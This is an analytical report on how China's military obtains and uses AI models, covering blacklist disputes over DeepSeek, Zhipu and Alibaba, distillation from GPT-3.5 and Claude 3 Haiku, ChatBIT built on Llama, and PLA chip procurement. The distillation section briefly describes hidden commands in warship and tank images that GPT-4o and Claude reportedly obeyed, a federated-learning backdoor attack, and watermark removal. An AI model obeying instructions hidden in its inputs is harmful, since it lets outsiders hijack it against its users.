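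The official also said that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, and that it had tried to get restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official declined to say whether that attempt had succeeded. Even if true, these allegations would not show that DeepSeek works for the PLA.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices, its chips or the shell companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to a request for comment. DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence either way, because the company seldom talks to reporters and has much less American business to protect than Alibaba, which has strongly denied similar accusations.

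The official may well have had classified intelligence to support this, but outsiders can't assess that intelligence, so the claim that DeepSeek directly serves the military remains an official allegation. The public evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence that military units want DeepSeek's models.

### Approved for a blacklist but not added

The US government came close to acting on the allegation. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations to which American companies may not send goods, software or technology without a license. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments decide together whom to add. They need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company's activities threaten US national security or foreign policy interests, which is a much lower standard than proof in court.

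In 2025 the committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the US Entity List, according to a Reuters report summarized in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). According to the account relayed in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026), DeepSeek was to be listed on the ground that it supported China's military and intelligence operations. That reason closely matches what the State Department official had said. The approval suggests that officials in other departments also found the case adequate, but they may all have been relying on the same intelligence.

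The Commerce Department then held off, which Reuters' sources attributed to the administration's wish to avoid a new trade dispute with Beijing. Guancha's *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the department had made no additions to the list since October 2025. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap in more than a decade. DeepSeek's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean officials cleared it.

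There has been no public report of a DeepSeek listing since then. In June 2026, when reporters asked about the delay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls. In the remarks Global Times quotes, he did not address whether DeepSeek serves the military.

DeepSeek is also not on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) updated on June 8. The list, required by Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law, covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. That may be why DeepSeek is not on it, but the Pentagon does not explain omissions.

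In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with other companies' products and services developed using DeepSeek, according to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). China also objected to this ban. The ban is meant to protect American government systems, so an agency could reasonably want it even if DeepSeek had never dealt with the PLA.

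### Visitors at Zhipu's headquarters

The House committees allege that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, IANS reports. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence (intercepting communications), cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and Zhipu.

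US intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgment based on credible and plausible information that is not strong enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. If the committees mean the same thing, they consider a channel likely but could be wrong. Their report has a classified annex, so they may have unpublished evidence.

The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been buying a model, asking for help with one they already had, recruiting engineers or surveying the market. If they also visited Moonshot, Baidu and other developers in Beijing, the visits to Zhipu would look more like a market survey and less like a special relationship.

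Still, people who visited Zhipu repeatedly probably wanted something other than its public models, which anyone can download. The latest visit was in August, the month Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 without immediately publishing the weights. A cyber unit with a channel to the company might have tried to get the model early, or a version without the safeguards. But IANS does not give the day of the visit, and no public evidence connects it to GLM-5.3.

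The committees presented the visits separately from the purchasing records, which include the October 2024 notice for GLM models on an office network. That notice has no known link to the 1st Bureau.

Zhipu was already under American restrictions. The Commerce Department added it and several subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025, saying they advanced China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The description was broad and named no military customer or project. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. That prediction has held up fairly well for its technical work, at least, since Zhipu released GLM-5.3 while on the list. IANS's account of the House report includes no reply from Zhipu about the visits.

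### Alibaba and the regulator argument

The most serious public allegation against Alibaba is that it gave the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States. A White House memo made this claim, according to a November 2025 Financial Times report. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba called it completely false.

Seven months later, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. It says Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that manages state-owned companies, and that it contributes to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The entry does not mention Qwen, a military contract or the operations described in the memo. The entries for Baidu and the AI company SenseTime give the same two grounds.

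The Pentagon ties other companies on the list to the military more directly. It lists Tencent as indirectly affiliated with the PLA itself and cites a military production license for Geosun, a navigation company. The published grounds are weak evidence that Alibaba helps the military, but officials may have kept stronger evidence secret, since the law requires them to publish only the unclassified part of the list.

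Alibaba sued the US Defense Department in federal court in San Jose later in June. The company argued that it has an independent board, no military certification or license, and no relationship with the state-assets commission (Tang 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). It must follow the ministry's rules, as American companies operating in China do, but it wrote that "a regulator is not an affiliate." A spokesperson told Global Times that Alibaba was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy.

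The Pentagon's best answer is that this ministry, besides regulating websites, oversees the agency responsible for the defense industry and runs the Seven Sons universities. But every large internet company in China has to deal with the ministry, so a tie to it does little to distinguish military suppliers from other firms.

The court has not settled this argument. On October 26 a judge granted Alibaba a preliminary injunction, but only against a related lobbying ban. A new law barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for listed Chinese firms, and Washington's lobbying firms had rushed to drop Alibaba and others, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The judge ordered the government to stop enforcing the ban in Alibaba's case and did not rule on the listing itself, according to ifeng's *阿里巴巴胜诉：美法官叫停特朗普政府针对国防部黑名单的禁令*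 (2026). Alibaba may find the main case harder, because another judge ruled against the drone maker DJI in a similar challenge in 2025. DJI has appealed.

| Company | Entity List | Pentagon list, June 2026 | Main public allegation of direct help | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Approved in 2025, not added as of June 2026 | No | Technology services to PLA research institutions | None known |
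| Zhipu | Yes, since January 2025 | No | A channel to a PLA cyber unit | Rejected the 2025 listing; no known reply on the visits |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | Technical support for operations against US targets | Denies it and is suing over the listing |

The lists are a poor guide to how closely a company works with the PLA, because each has its own legal test and trade diplomacy affects which companies are added.

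### What Chinese law can compel

American officials often argue that a Chinese company's intentions hardly matter because it cannot refuse the state. The office of Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, says Chinese companies must put the Communist Party's goals first when they conflict with US law. This political claim is broader than the text of any Chinese statute, but several laws do give the state strong powers.

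The most relevant law is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help, and Article 5 counts the military's intelligence bodies among those agencies. The 1st Bureau could therefore probably use this law to ask Zhipu for help. Other laws require companies to give data to security agencies. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 also lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has declared a mobilization.

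China's intelligence law does not define how much help agencies can demand, and it requires them to respect the rights of organizations and individuals. But a company that objected would have little protection, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

In peacetime, a military hospital that wants software for medical records would normally buy it, and this is not intelligence work. The PLA could give companies orders in an emergency, but the CSET award data show it acting as a customer, paying hundreds of private firms, many of which had to compete for the work.

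Because the government can legally compel companies to help, a company's denial can reassure Washington only so much. Alibaba could be telling the truth about its past and still receive an order next year. But the power's existence is not evidence that anyone has used it, or that DeepSeek helped "willingly", as the State Department official claimed.

The Pentagon's policy similarly aims to counter the PLA's access to technology from organizations that "appear to be civilian entities", according to a press release quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*. On this reasoning, the PLA's access to the technology matters more than the developer's consent.

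### Where the company's role matters

Whether the accusation is true matters to a company because it can face sanctions. A Pentagon listing carried no automatic penalty when Congress created the list. It now exposes a company to contracting restrictions, export rules for military users and a higher risk of limits on American investors, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The contracting ban took effect on June 30, 2026, and extends to indirect purchases a year later, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026). These measures can hurt Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, far more than they could hurt DeepSeek.

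The Entity List would matter more to DeepSeek. Reuters reported that in June 2025 Chinese companies could still legally rent restricted American chips in data centers outside China, unless they were on a US trade blacklist. Being listed would have prevented DeepSeek from legally renting chips this way.

The distinction also affects companies' incentives. A developer can refuse military customers, but it can't stop the military from downloading its public models. If Washington blacklists developers merely because the PLA uses those models, a developer gains nothing by refusing to work with the PLA directly, and can avoid the risk only by keeping its models closed. A blacklist based on evidence of direct help would at least give it a reason to refuse. The question of what a company knew also arises for American suppliers. In June 2025, US officials had not alleged that Nvidia knew of any military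 work. A House chairman has since accused Nvidia of giving DeepSeek technical help.

None of this changes much for a military unit that already has the model files. The Entity List restricts American exports to Zhipu, but it does not stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.3. A hospital that runs R1 on its own servers could keep using it even if the US government put DeepSeek on all of its restriction lists.

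Direct help from a developer matters most to the PLA when the developer can offer something better than what it has published, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or engineers who know how to adapt it. That advantage may be small now, since Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights only two weeks after announcing the model, but it could grow. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If developers stopped publishing weights as a result, military units would need the companies' cooperation to get new models.

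## Military laboratories that train on the outputs of American models

A laboratory can buy answers from a model whose weights are private and use them to train its own model. Researchers with ties to China's military and defense industry have done this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Others have adapted Meta's open-weight Llama models. None of the three American companies is known to have agreed to these uses. The resulting models perform narrow tasks, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from research papers, which are the weakest kind of evidence.

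### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). In its original form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers. For a photograph of a warship, the teacher might assign 90 percent to "warship", 9 percent to "ferry" and 1 percent to "aircraft". The student learns from all three numbers, which also indicate that warships look more like ferries than like aircraft.

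With language models, distillation now often means having one model write training data for another. Researchers collect prompts for the task they care about, send them to the teacher and save its answers, sometimes with the reasoning that led to them. They throw out or correct the bad answers. Then they adjust the student's weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

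Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and P_θ is the probability the student gives that token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over every token of every saved answer, and it shrinks as the student gives those tokens higher probability. Once trained, the student runs without the teacher or an internet connection.

The student model learns only from the teacher's collected answers, so it doesn't fully copy the teacher. Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model. Distillation works best for one well-defined task. A small model trained to imitate everything a large one does tends to fail on prompts unlike its training examples.

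A student model can also be too small. In *Stratos* (2025), a study of an automated distillation system, researchers used a 72-billion-parameter teacher to produce 10,000 worked mathematics examples, but students with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters still missed the target accuracy.

Distillation does not always transfer skills and facts between models equally well. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested the two separately, using invented facts and an invented skill. The facts were random tables that a model could only memorize, and the skill was combining table entries in branching calculations. Student models whose teacher had learned the skill solved 79 percent of calculations with an unfamiliar structure, compared with under 1 percent for a control group. Student models whose teacher had learned the extra facts answered only 13 percent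 of direct questions about them.

This result applies when the teacher scores the student's own writing token by token, which requires access to the teacher's probabilities. When Tang and Yang reversed the direction in which they measured the mismatch between the two models, the student learned many more facts. An outsider has to train on a closed model's saved answers, which corresponds to this second version. A laboratory's model can therefore learn facts from GPT-3.5, but only those in the collected answers, along with any mistakes they contain.

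### What the July 2026 review counted

At the end of July 2026, Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in a story that AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analyzed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases. Cheung published his own account in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026).

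The total shows that Chinese military researchers are interested in distillation, but it does not mean that 80 projects copied American models. Some of the papers describe shrinking an image model, with no sign of an American teacher. In others, distillation serves a different purpose. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide a model's origins. Its title, however, refers to a backdoor attack in federated learning, meaning that one of several parties training a model together secretly tampers with it. Another of his cases, from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, concerns commands hidden in pictures of tanks and warships, which GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed. This technique hijacks a model and does not require training a student model.

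Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models. The clearest example he gives is a 2024 paper by Li Ronghan and colleagues, four of them from Xidian University and one from a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They wanted small models to reason step by step, which normally takes tens of billions of parameters. According to Cheung's review, they had OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produce eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported a great improvement in the small model trained on these answers. The abstract covers common-sense, mathematical and logical reasoning and mentions no military task.

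A paper with authors from the PLA's Cyberspace Force deals more directly with concealment. It examines how to remove watermarks, hidden patterns that let a developer recognize its model's influence on another model, while keeping the abilities the student model learned from its teacher. This would be more useful to a company that sells its student model openly than to a military unit that runs one on a closed network.

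Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between an experiment and its publication, so the papers mostly describe work with models from 2023 and 2024. He treats them as showing the minimum extent of the practice, and the laboratories may well have since begun training on the outputs of better models. Even so, he concludes that distillation of Western models is important but "not decisive" for Chinese AI.

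### Unit 96941 and the Notre Dame experiment

The best-known case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, whose unit numbers begin with 96. Six of its researchers wanted software that could write code summaries, which are one-sentence descriptions, for programmers, of what a piece of code does.

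*Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You Gang, Liu Wenjie and colleagues, 2025) says that ChatGPT summarizes code well but that programmers would have to send their code to an untrusted third party. The researchers instead trained an open-source model with 350 million parameters on examples of GPT-3.5's output. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. At 16 bits per parameter, their model takes up 0.7 GB, about a two-hundredth of the memory that the military hospital's R1-70B needs.

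The abstract follows, almost sentence by sentence, that of an American paper from two years earlier, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023). Both papers used the same teacher model and the same size of student model, and both raised the same concern about losing custody of code. Su and McMillan, at the University of Notre Dame, sent GPT-3.5 about 2.15 million pieces of Java code from open-source projects and asked for a one-sentence description of each. They then showed 15 programmers 30 pieces of code each, with GPT-3.5's summary and the original developers' own. The programmers preferred GPT-3.5's in 80 percent of comparisons, which made its answers better training material than human ones. The finished student model ran on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

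The PLA unit probably used GPT-3.5 to summarize harmless code and meant the student model to handle sensitive code on the unit's own network. Reuters reported that the unit used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code", but sending secret code to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose of the method, and the abstract by You Gang and colleagues does not mention military code.

The unit may not have contacted OpenAI, since Su and McMillan had made their code and GPT-3.5's answers public. Reuters describes the student model as domestic, but the abstract describes it only as open source. If the unit also used the Notre Dame model, both the teacher model and the student model were American. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters.

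### Claude as a writer of practice data

Researchers at the North University of China, which grew out of the weapons industry and still has close ties to it, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. To build one, a researcher can ask a larger model for hundreds of invented posts of each kind, such as rumors, threats and ordinary complaints, and train a small model to tell them apart. This is much quicker than finding and labeling real examples of the rare kinds.

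The researchers proposed using their classifier for social media monitoring and content moderation. Censors, police and internet companies do that work, so the case is weak evidence about military capability despite the university's background. Haiku was also the smallest and cheapest model in Anthropic's Claude 3 family.

Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to companies controlled from Beijing, and that it monitors for violations. It would have trouble detecting a case like this one, because a censor's request for sample posts looks the same as a request from a company moderating its comment section. Toner warns that stricter measures against distillation would probably block legitimate customers too.

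Anthropic added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. This is a concern for a model that writes attack code or answers questions about weapons, but it hardly matters for a classifier, which outputs only a label.

### Shrinking image models for drones

Two of the more military projects in Reuters' review have no reported connection to an American model. In a 2024 paper, researchers at NUDT used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could analyze live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science used distillation to run a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines, AsiaOne reports.

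This is distillation in its 2015 sense. A laboratory trains or downloads a large image model, then trains a small one to give nearly the same answers with less memory and power. The laboratory usually runs the large model on its own machines, so a foreign company cannot cut off access by closing an account. The technique is common in civilian engineering too, and Google uses it to make its fast Gemini Flash models from larger ones.

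A drone that only has to recognize ships doesn't need a general-purpose model. Neither project is evidence of a system in service, though, and recognizing targets is easier in a simulation than through smoke, spray and camouflage.

### ChatBIT

Other researchers used an American model's weights rather than its outputs. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama. ChatBIT became the standard example of the PLA using American open-weight AI and is the adapted Llama model that Haver describes in her study of Chinese military intelligence.

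In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could answer questions about publicly available military information while making up less. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, three at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and one at a civilian university. The Beijing Institute of Technology is one of the Seven Sons, and its initials probably gave the chatbot its name.

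The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. The base model was probably the original Llama, released in February 2023, because the researchers call it "LLaMA-13B", the original's name, and compare ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama. Reuters, however, identifies the base model as Llama 2.

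Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, cites the ChatBIT paper in describing low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. The researcher leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a square table of weights *W*, the new table is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. In Llama-13B, a typical *W* has 5,120 rows and columns, or 26 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they hold about 82,000 numbers between them, or 0.3 percent as many.

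The training took little computing. If each record had 500 tokens, the data set came to 50 million tokens, while Meta had trained the original model on a trillion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the data takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. One AI chip doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish that pass in 11 hours.

The reported gains over Vicuna were also small.

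| Measure | What it compares with a reference answer | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of words in the model's answer | 2.4 points |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 3.2 points |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighboring words | 2.3 points |
| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of words in the same order | 1.6 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but these measures only count shared words and cannot establish that. An answer that gives a missile's range as 300 km scores almost as well as one that gives the correct 3,000 km. ChatBIT was also trained on military dialogues, so it could score higher just by matching their vocabulary and usual length. The researchers did give examples of better content, including a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna did not.

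Some news reports suggested that ChatBIT was about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. They garbled a claim about Vicuna, whose developers said it reached 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality in a test judged by GPT-4. ChatBIT's researchers did not say whether the model had entered service, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

Llama's license forbids military use, but the researchers used it anyway. Meta said the PLA was not authorized to use Llama, and the Pentagon said it was monitoring competitors' AI capabilities. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, notes that Meta changed its policy that same month to let US agencies and defense contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence.

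Arms makers were experimenting with Llama too. Researchers at AVIC used Llama 2 to choose a general strategy for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while faster software made the moment-to-moment adjustments. Cheung's 2024 article reports that this raised reward scores, which training software gives for good behavior, by about 25 to 31 percent. The scores don't directly measure how many aircraft survived. At Norinco, researchers used Llama 2 to make simulated troops behave more realistically in exercises. Chinese researchers complained that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text and too little military material, so they collected their own data.

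### Old models for modest tasks

Chinese laboratories could already do such work without American models. *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning a Chinese GLM model to extract names, relationships and events from public texts. Most of the team worked at an institute of the missile maker CASIC. A few months earlier, ChatBIT's developers had chosen Llama for much the same field. In public security, most of the distillation in Cheung's review appears to use Chinese teacher models. For example, one CETC institute distilled large security models to run inside street cameras.

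Contractors also combine models from different sources. DataExa offers its Tianji military model with 7, 14, 72 or more than 130 billion parameters and can add DeepSeek, according to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. The first three sizes match Qwen models that Alibaba published in 2023, and the last resembles Zhipu's GLM-130B, so DataExa may have adapted those models. The company says a joint command center used Tianji to cut the sequence of threat assessment, target assignment and damage assessment to 8 seconds. Most missiles would still be in flight after 8 seconds, so the figure probably comes from a simulation or excludes the attack itself.

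GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 13-billion-parameter Llama were well short of the best models available when these researchers published, but they were good enough for summarizing code, inventing sample posts and answering questions about foreign armies. DeepSeek and Qwen models can now serve as the teacher models in such projects, and a laboratory that runs them on its own servers can collect their full reasoning without any company seeing the prompts. If those models were distilled from American ones, as US officials allege, the PLA benefits indirectly from American technology, a channel McFaul and Bresnick also point out.

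Training on the outputs of a better American model would help more with tasks that current Chinese models do unreliably, such as carrying a long cyberattack through to the end. But a model trained to do this would have to be fairly large, and its developers would need many examples of successful attacks. American companies try hardest to detect requests for that kind of material.

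## The chips on which the military runs these models

DeepSeek's models are free to download, but a military unit still has to buy or rent chips to run them. Chinese military buyers have kept asking for Nvidia chips, including ones that American rules bar them from getting, while also ordering machines built with Huawei chips. Public records are good evidence of this demand, but much weaker evidence of how many chips the PLA has or which ones run DeepSeek.

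### Three requests for Nvidia chips

In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s for work with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, McFaul and Bresnick report. This request is the clearest link between a commercial model and a restricted chip. The laboratory's work was on electromagnetic and infrared characterization, which means modeling how an object such as an aircraft appears on radar or a heat sensor. Engineers use the results to recognize other countries' aircraft and to make their own harder to detect.

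Physics software calculates how radar waves scatter off a wing by solving equations for the waves across a detailed model of the aircraft's surface. A language model can't do this calculation, but it could write the simulation code, set up hundreds of runs or sort the results. H100s suit both language models and physics simulations because they are also fast at the high-precision arithmetic that many simulations need and most AI chips handle poorly.

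Sixteen H100s are far more than the laboratory would need just to run the two models. The chips have 80 GB of memory each, or 1,280 GB in total, and the models together take up about 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Retraining a model takes much more memory because the software has to store several extra numbers for every weight. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would just fit on the sixteen chips. The laboratory may therefore have planned to fine-tune DeepSeek-70B on its own data, or it may simply have asked for two standard eight-chip servers. No public evidence shows that the chips arrived.

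Two other requests that McFaul and Bresnick describe have no stated connection to a language model. In one, from July 2025, a military buyer wanted a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", a vague phrase that could cover weapons modeling and many other uses. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 export rules. It calculates far more slowly than an H100 but has more memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

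In July 2024, half a year before DeepSeek released R1, a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. A core hour is one processor core working for an hour, so the request equals about 1,140 cores running for a year. Scientists usually buy computing this way for physics or weather simulations. The request is therefore better evidence of how the PLA gets access to American chips than of how it uses language models.

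### Bought, awarded and rented

McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the corporate data company WireScreen examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

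The title claims more than these counts can support, because Billman describes the records as tenders, which are requests for bids. Some of the A100 records may also date from before the United States banned the chip's export to China in 2022. Many of the uses did not involve language models. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program, and Tom's Hardware reports that other buyers' uses included nuclear explosion simulations and war games.

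In the largest award WireScreen documents, NUDT, the military's technology university, gave the distributor Digital China a 396 million yuan ($55 million) contract for a cluster of 474 computers. That is an average of 835,000 yuan per computer, including networking. In October 2026 another university agreed to pay slightly more than that for two Nvidia H200s, so most of the computers in NUDT's cluster probably hold few top-end chips or none.

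Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, named a local supplier for the two H200s on October 21, at a price of 874,700 yuan. Reuters found the case, and AsiaOne carried the story as *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The Trump administration has allowed some H200 sales to China, but not to this university. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that the published result does not confirm that the supplier delivered the chips or show where it got them.

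Smaller purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes involve few chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from a Washington research organization, counts at least 56 restricted chips in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, worth 11.9 million yuan. That many chips would fill seven ordinary servers. Most of the examples have only indirect ties to the defense industry, and one, at Shanghai Maritime University, was still a tender. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products, and they put the chips into large mixed orders where American regulators are less likely to notice them.

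Renting AI chips is even harder to detect than buying them. WireScreen reports that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles supplies and medical services, awarded the computing company Paratera a 20 million yuan contract for hours on AI chips. The chips stay in a commercial data center in China, and the military sends its jobs there, so no shipment crosses a border. At an assumed price of 10 yuan per chip-hour, the contract would buy two million hours, enough to run about 230 chips continuously for a year.

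However, rented chips don't suit most of the military's DeepSeek projects, because units that require the model to run on a closed network can't send their documents to a commercial data center. Renting makes more sense for simulations, or for training on data that isn't secret.

### The turn to Huawei

The contractor Shanxi 100 Trust sells the main alternative, servers built on Huawei's Ascend chips and Kunpeng general-purpose processors. Cheung and Lau found that its customers include the PLA and the missile and drone maker CASC. The company is the only wholly private firm in a national program to replace foreign information technology, and it advertises that its core components are Chinese-made.

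The firm's defense contracts are worth tens of millions of yuan, which would not be enough to buy a large number of servers. If an eight-chip Ascend server costs 1.5 million yuan, for example, 30 million yuan buys twenty servers with 160 chips. The contracts are for hardware, so they don't show which models the buyers later installed.

Cheung also told Reuters that the PLA had increased its use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. He based this on several hundred tenders from six months of 2025. Reuters could not confirm the increase, but it found military-linked buyers requesting and using Huawei chips, according to the article in the Taipei Times. The trend is plausible because Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese technology at the time, and McFaul and Bresnick separately found that many PLA requests require it.

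The contractors' claims are more doubtful than the trend. WireScreen found that military units often tried to put Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase would look domestic. This would be harder to do with a 100 Trust machine if the contract specifies Ascend chips by name.

PLA researchers cited in Cheung and Lau's survey say DeepSeek has cut the computing needed for advanced reasoning enough that it can run on Huawei's Ascend chips and even on Kirin, the processor in Huawei's phones. Civilian users have shown that this is true of Ascend, but a phone processor could run only the smallest distilled models.

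### Thirty-five patents and fifteen

Reuters used patent applications to try to measure the choice between American and Chinese chips. Among those filed over two years by NUDT and the Seven Sons, it found 35 that mentioned using Nvidia's A100 and 15 AI-related ones that cited Ascend hardware. In June 2025, the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied for a patent on software that finds targets in satellite or aerial images, and said it had trained the model on A100s.

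These applications do not show when the applicants acquired their chips. An applicant has to explain how an invention works and may mention the computer used to test it, but has no reason to give the purchase date or the seller. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, more than two years before the export ban, and the chip lasts for years. A laboratory that filed in 2025 could have bought its A100s in 2021, rented them shortly before filing or got them from a smuggler. The filing date shows only that the inventors had access to the chips by then, assuming they ran the tests on the hardware they named.

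Even a purchase made before the general ban might have been illegal. NUDT has been on the Entity List since 2015, so its suppliers already needed an American license for such chips.

The numbers are also a poor measure of how many chips the institutions own, because a dozen applications can mention the same server and a thousand chips that run office software may never be mentioned. The A100 also had a long head start because researchers had written most of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and moving it to Ascend takes work. The count does show that academics who work for the military were still relying on, or at least describing, American chips well after the ban. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who leads a research center at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

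### Nvidia's case and CSET's reply

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters in 2025 that the company cannot track individual resales of products it has already sold, but that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products doesn't enable anything new" or threaten national security. He said that using restricted chips for military work would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance from Nvidia, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications.

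In January 2026, Nvidia repeated that last claim, adding "with millions to spare", in a statement carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It compared the Chinese military depending on American technology to the American military using Chinese technology. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, likewise said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk.

Rizzo's point about quantity is strong if the PLA wants to train a leading model of its own, which takes thousands of chips. It is much weaker if the PLA downloads finished models. Sixteen H100s can run either of the models that the PLA laboratory named, and can probably retrain them as well. The argument about support is also weaker at this small scale. A big data center depends on the manufacturer's engineers and spare parts, but a laboratory with two servers can download most of the software it needs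 and tolerate a broken chip.

McFaul and Bresnick respond to Huang by pointing out that PLA units kept requesting American chips for military work, whatever the security risk. They admit that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of these chips from public procurement documents. Their evidence therefore refutes the idea that the PLA has no interest in Nvidia's products, but it does not show whether the PLA could manage without them.

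The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sided with CSET in its annual report of November 18, 2026. It found that chips from Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon still trail American ones and called the resulting gap in computing "substantial" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). That gap is between the two countries as a whole, so China's military could still have enough chips if it needs few or gets them first.

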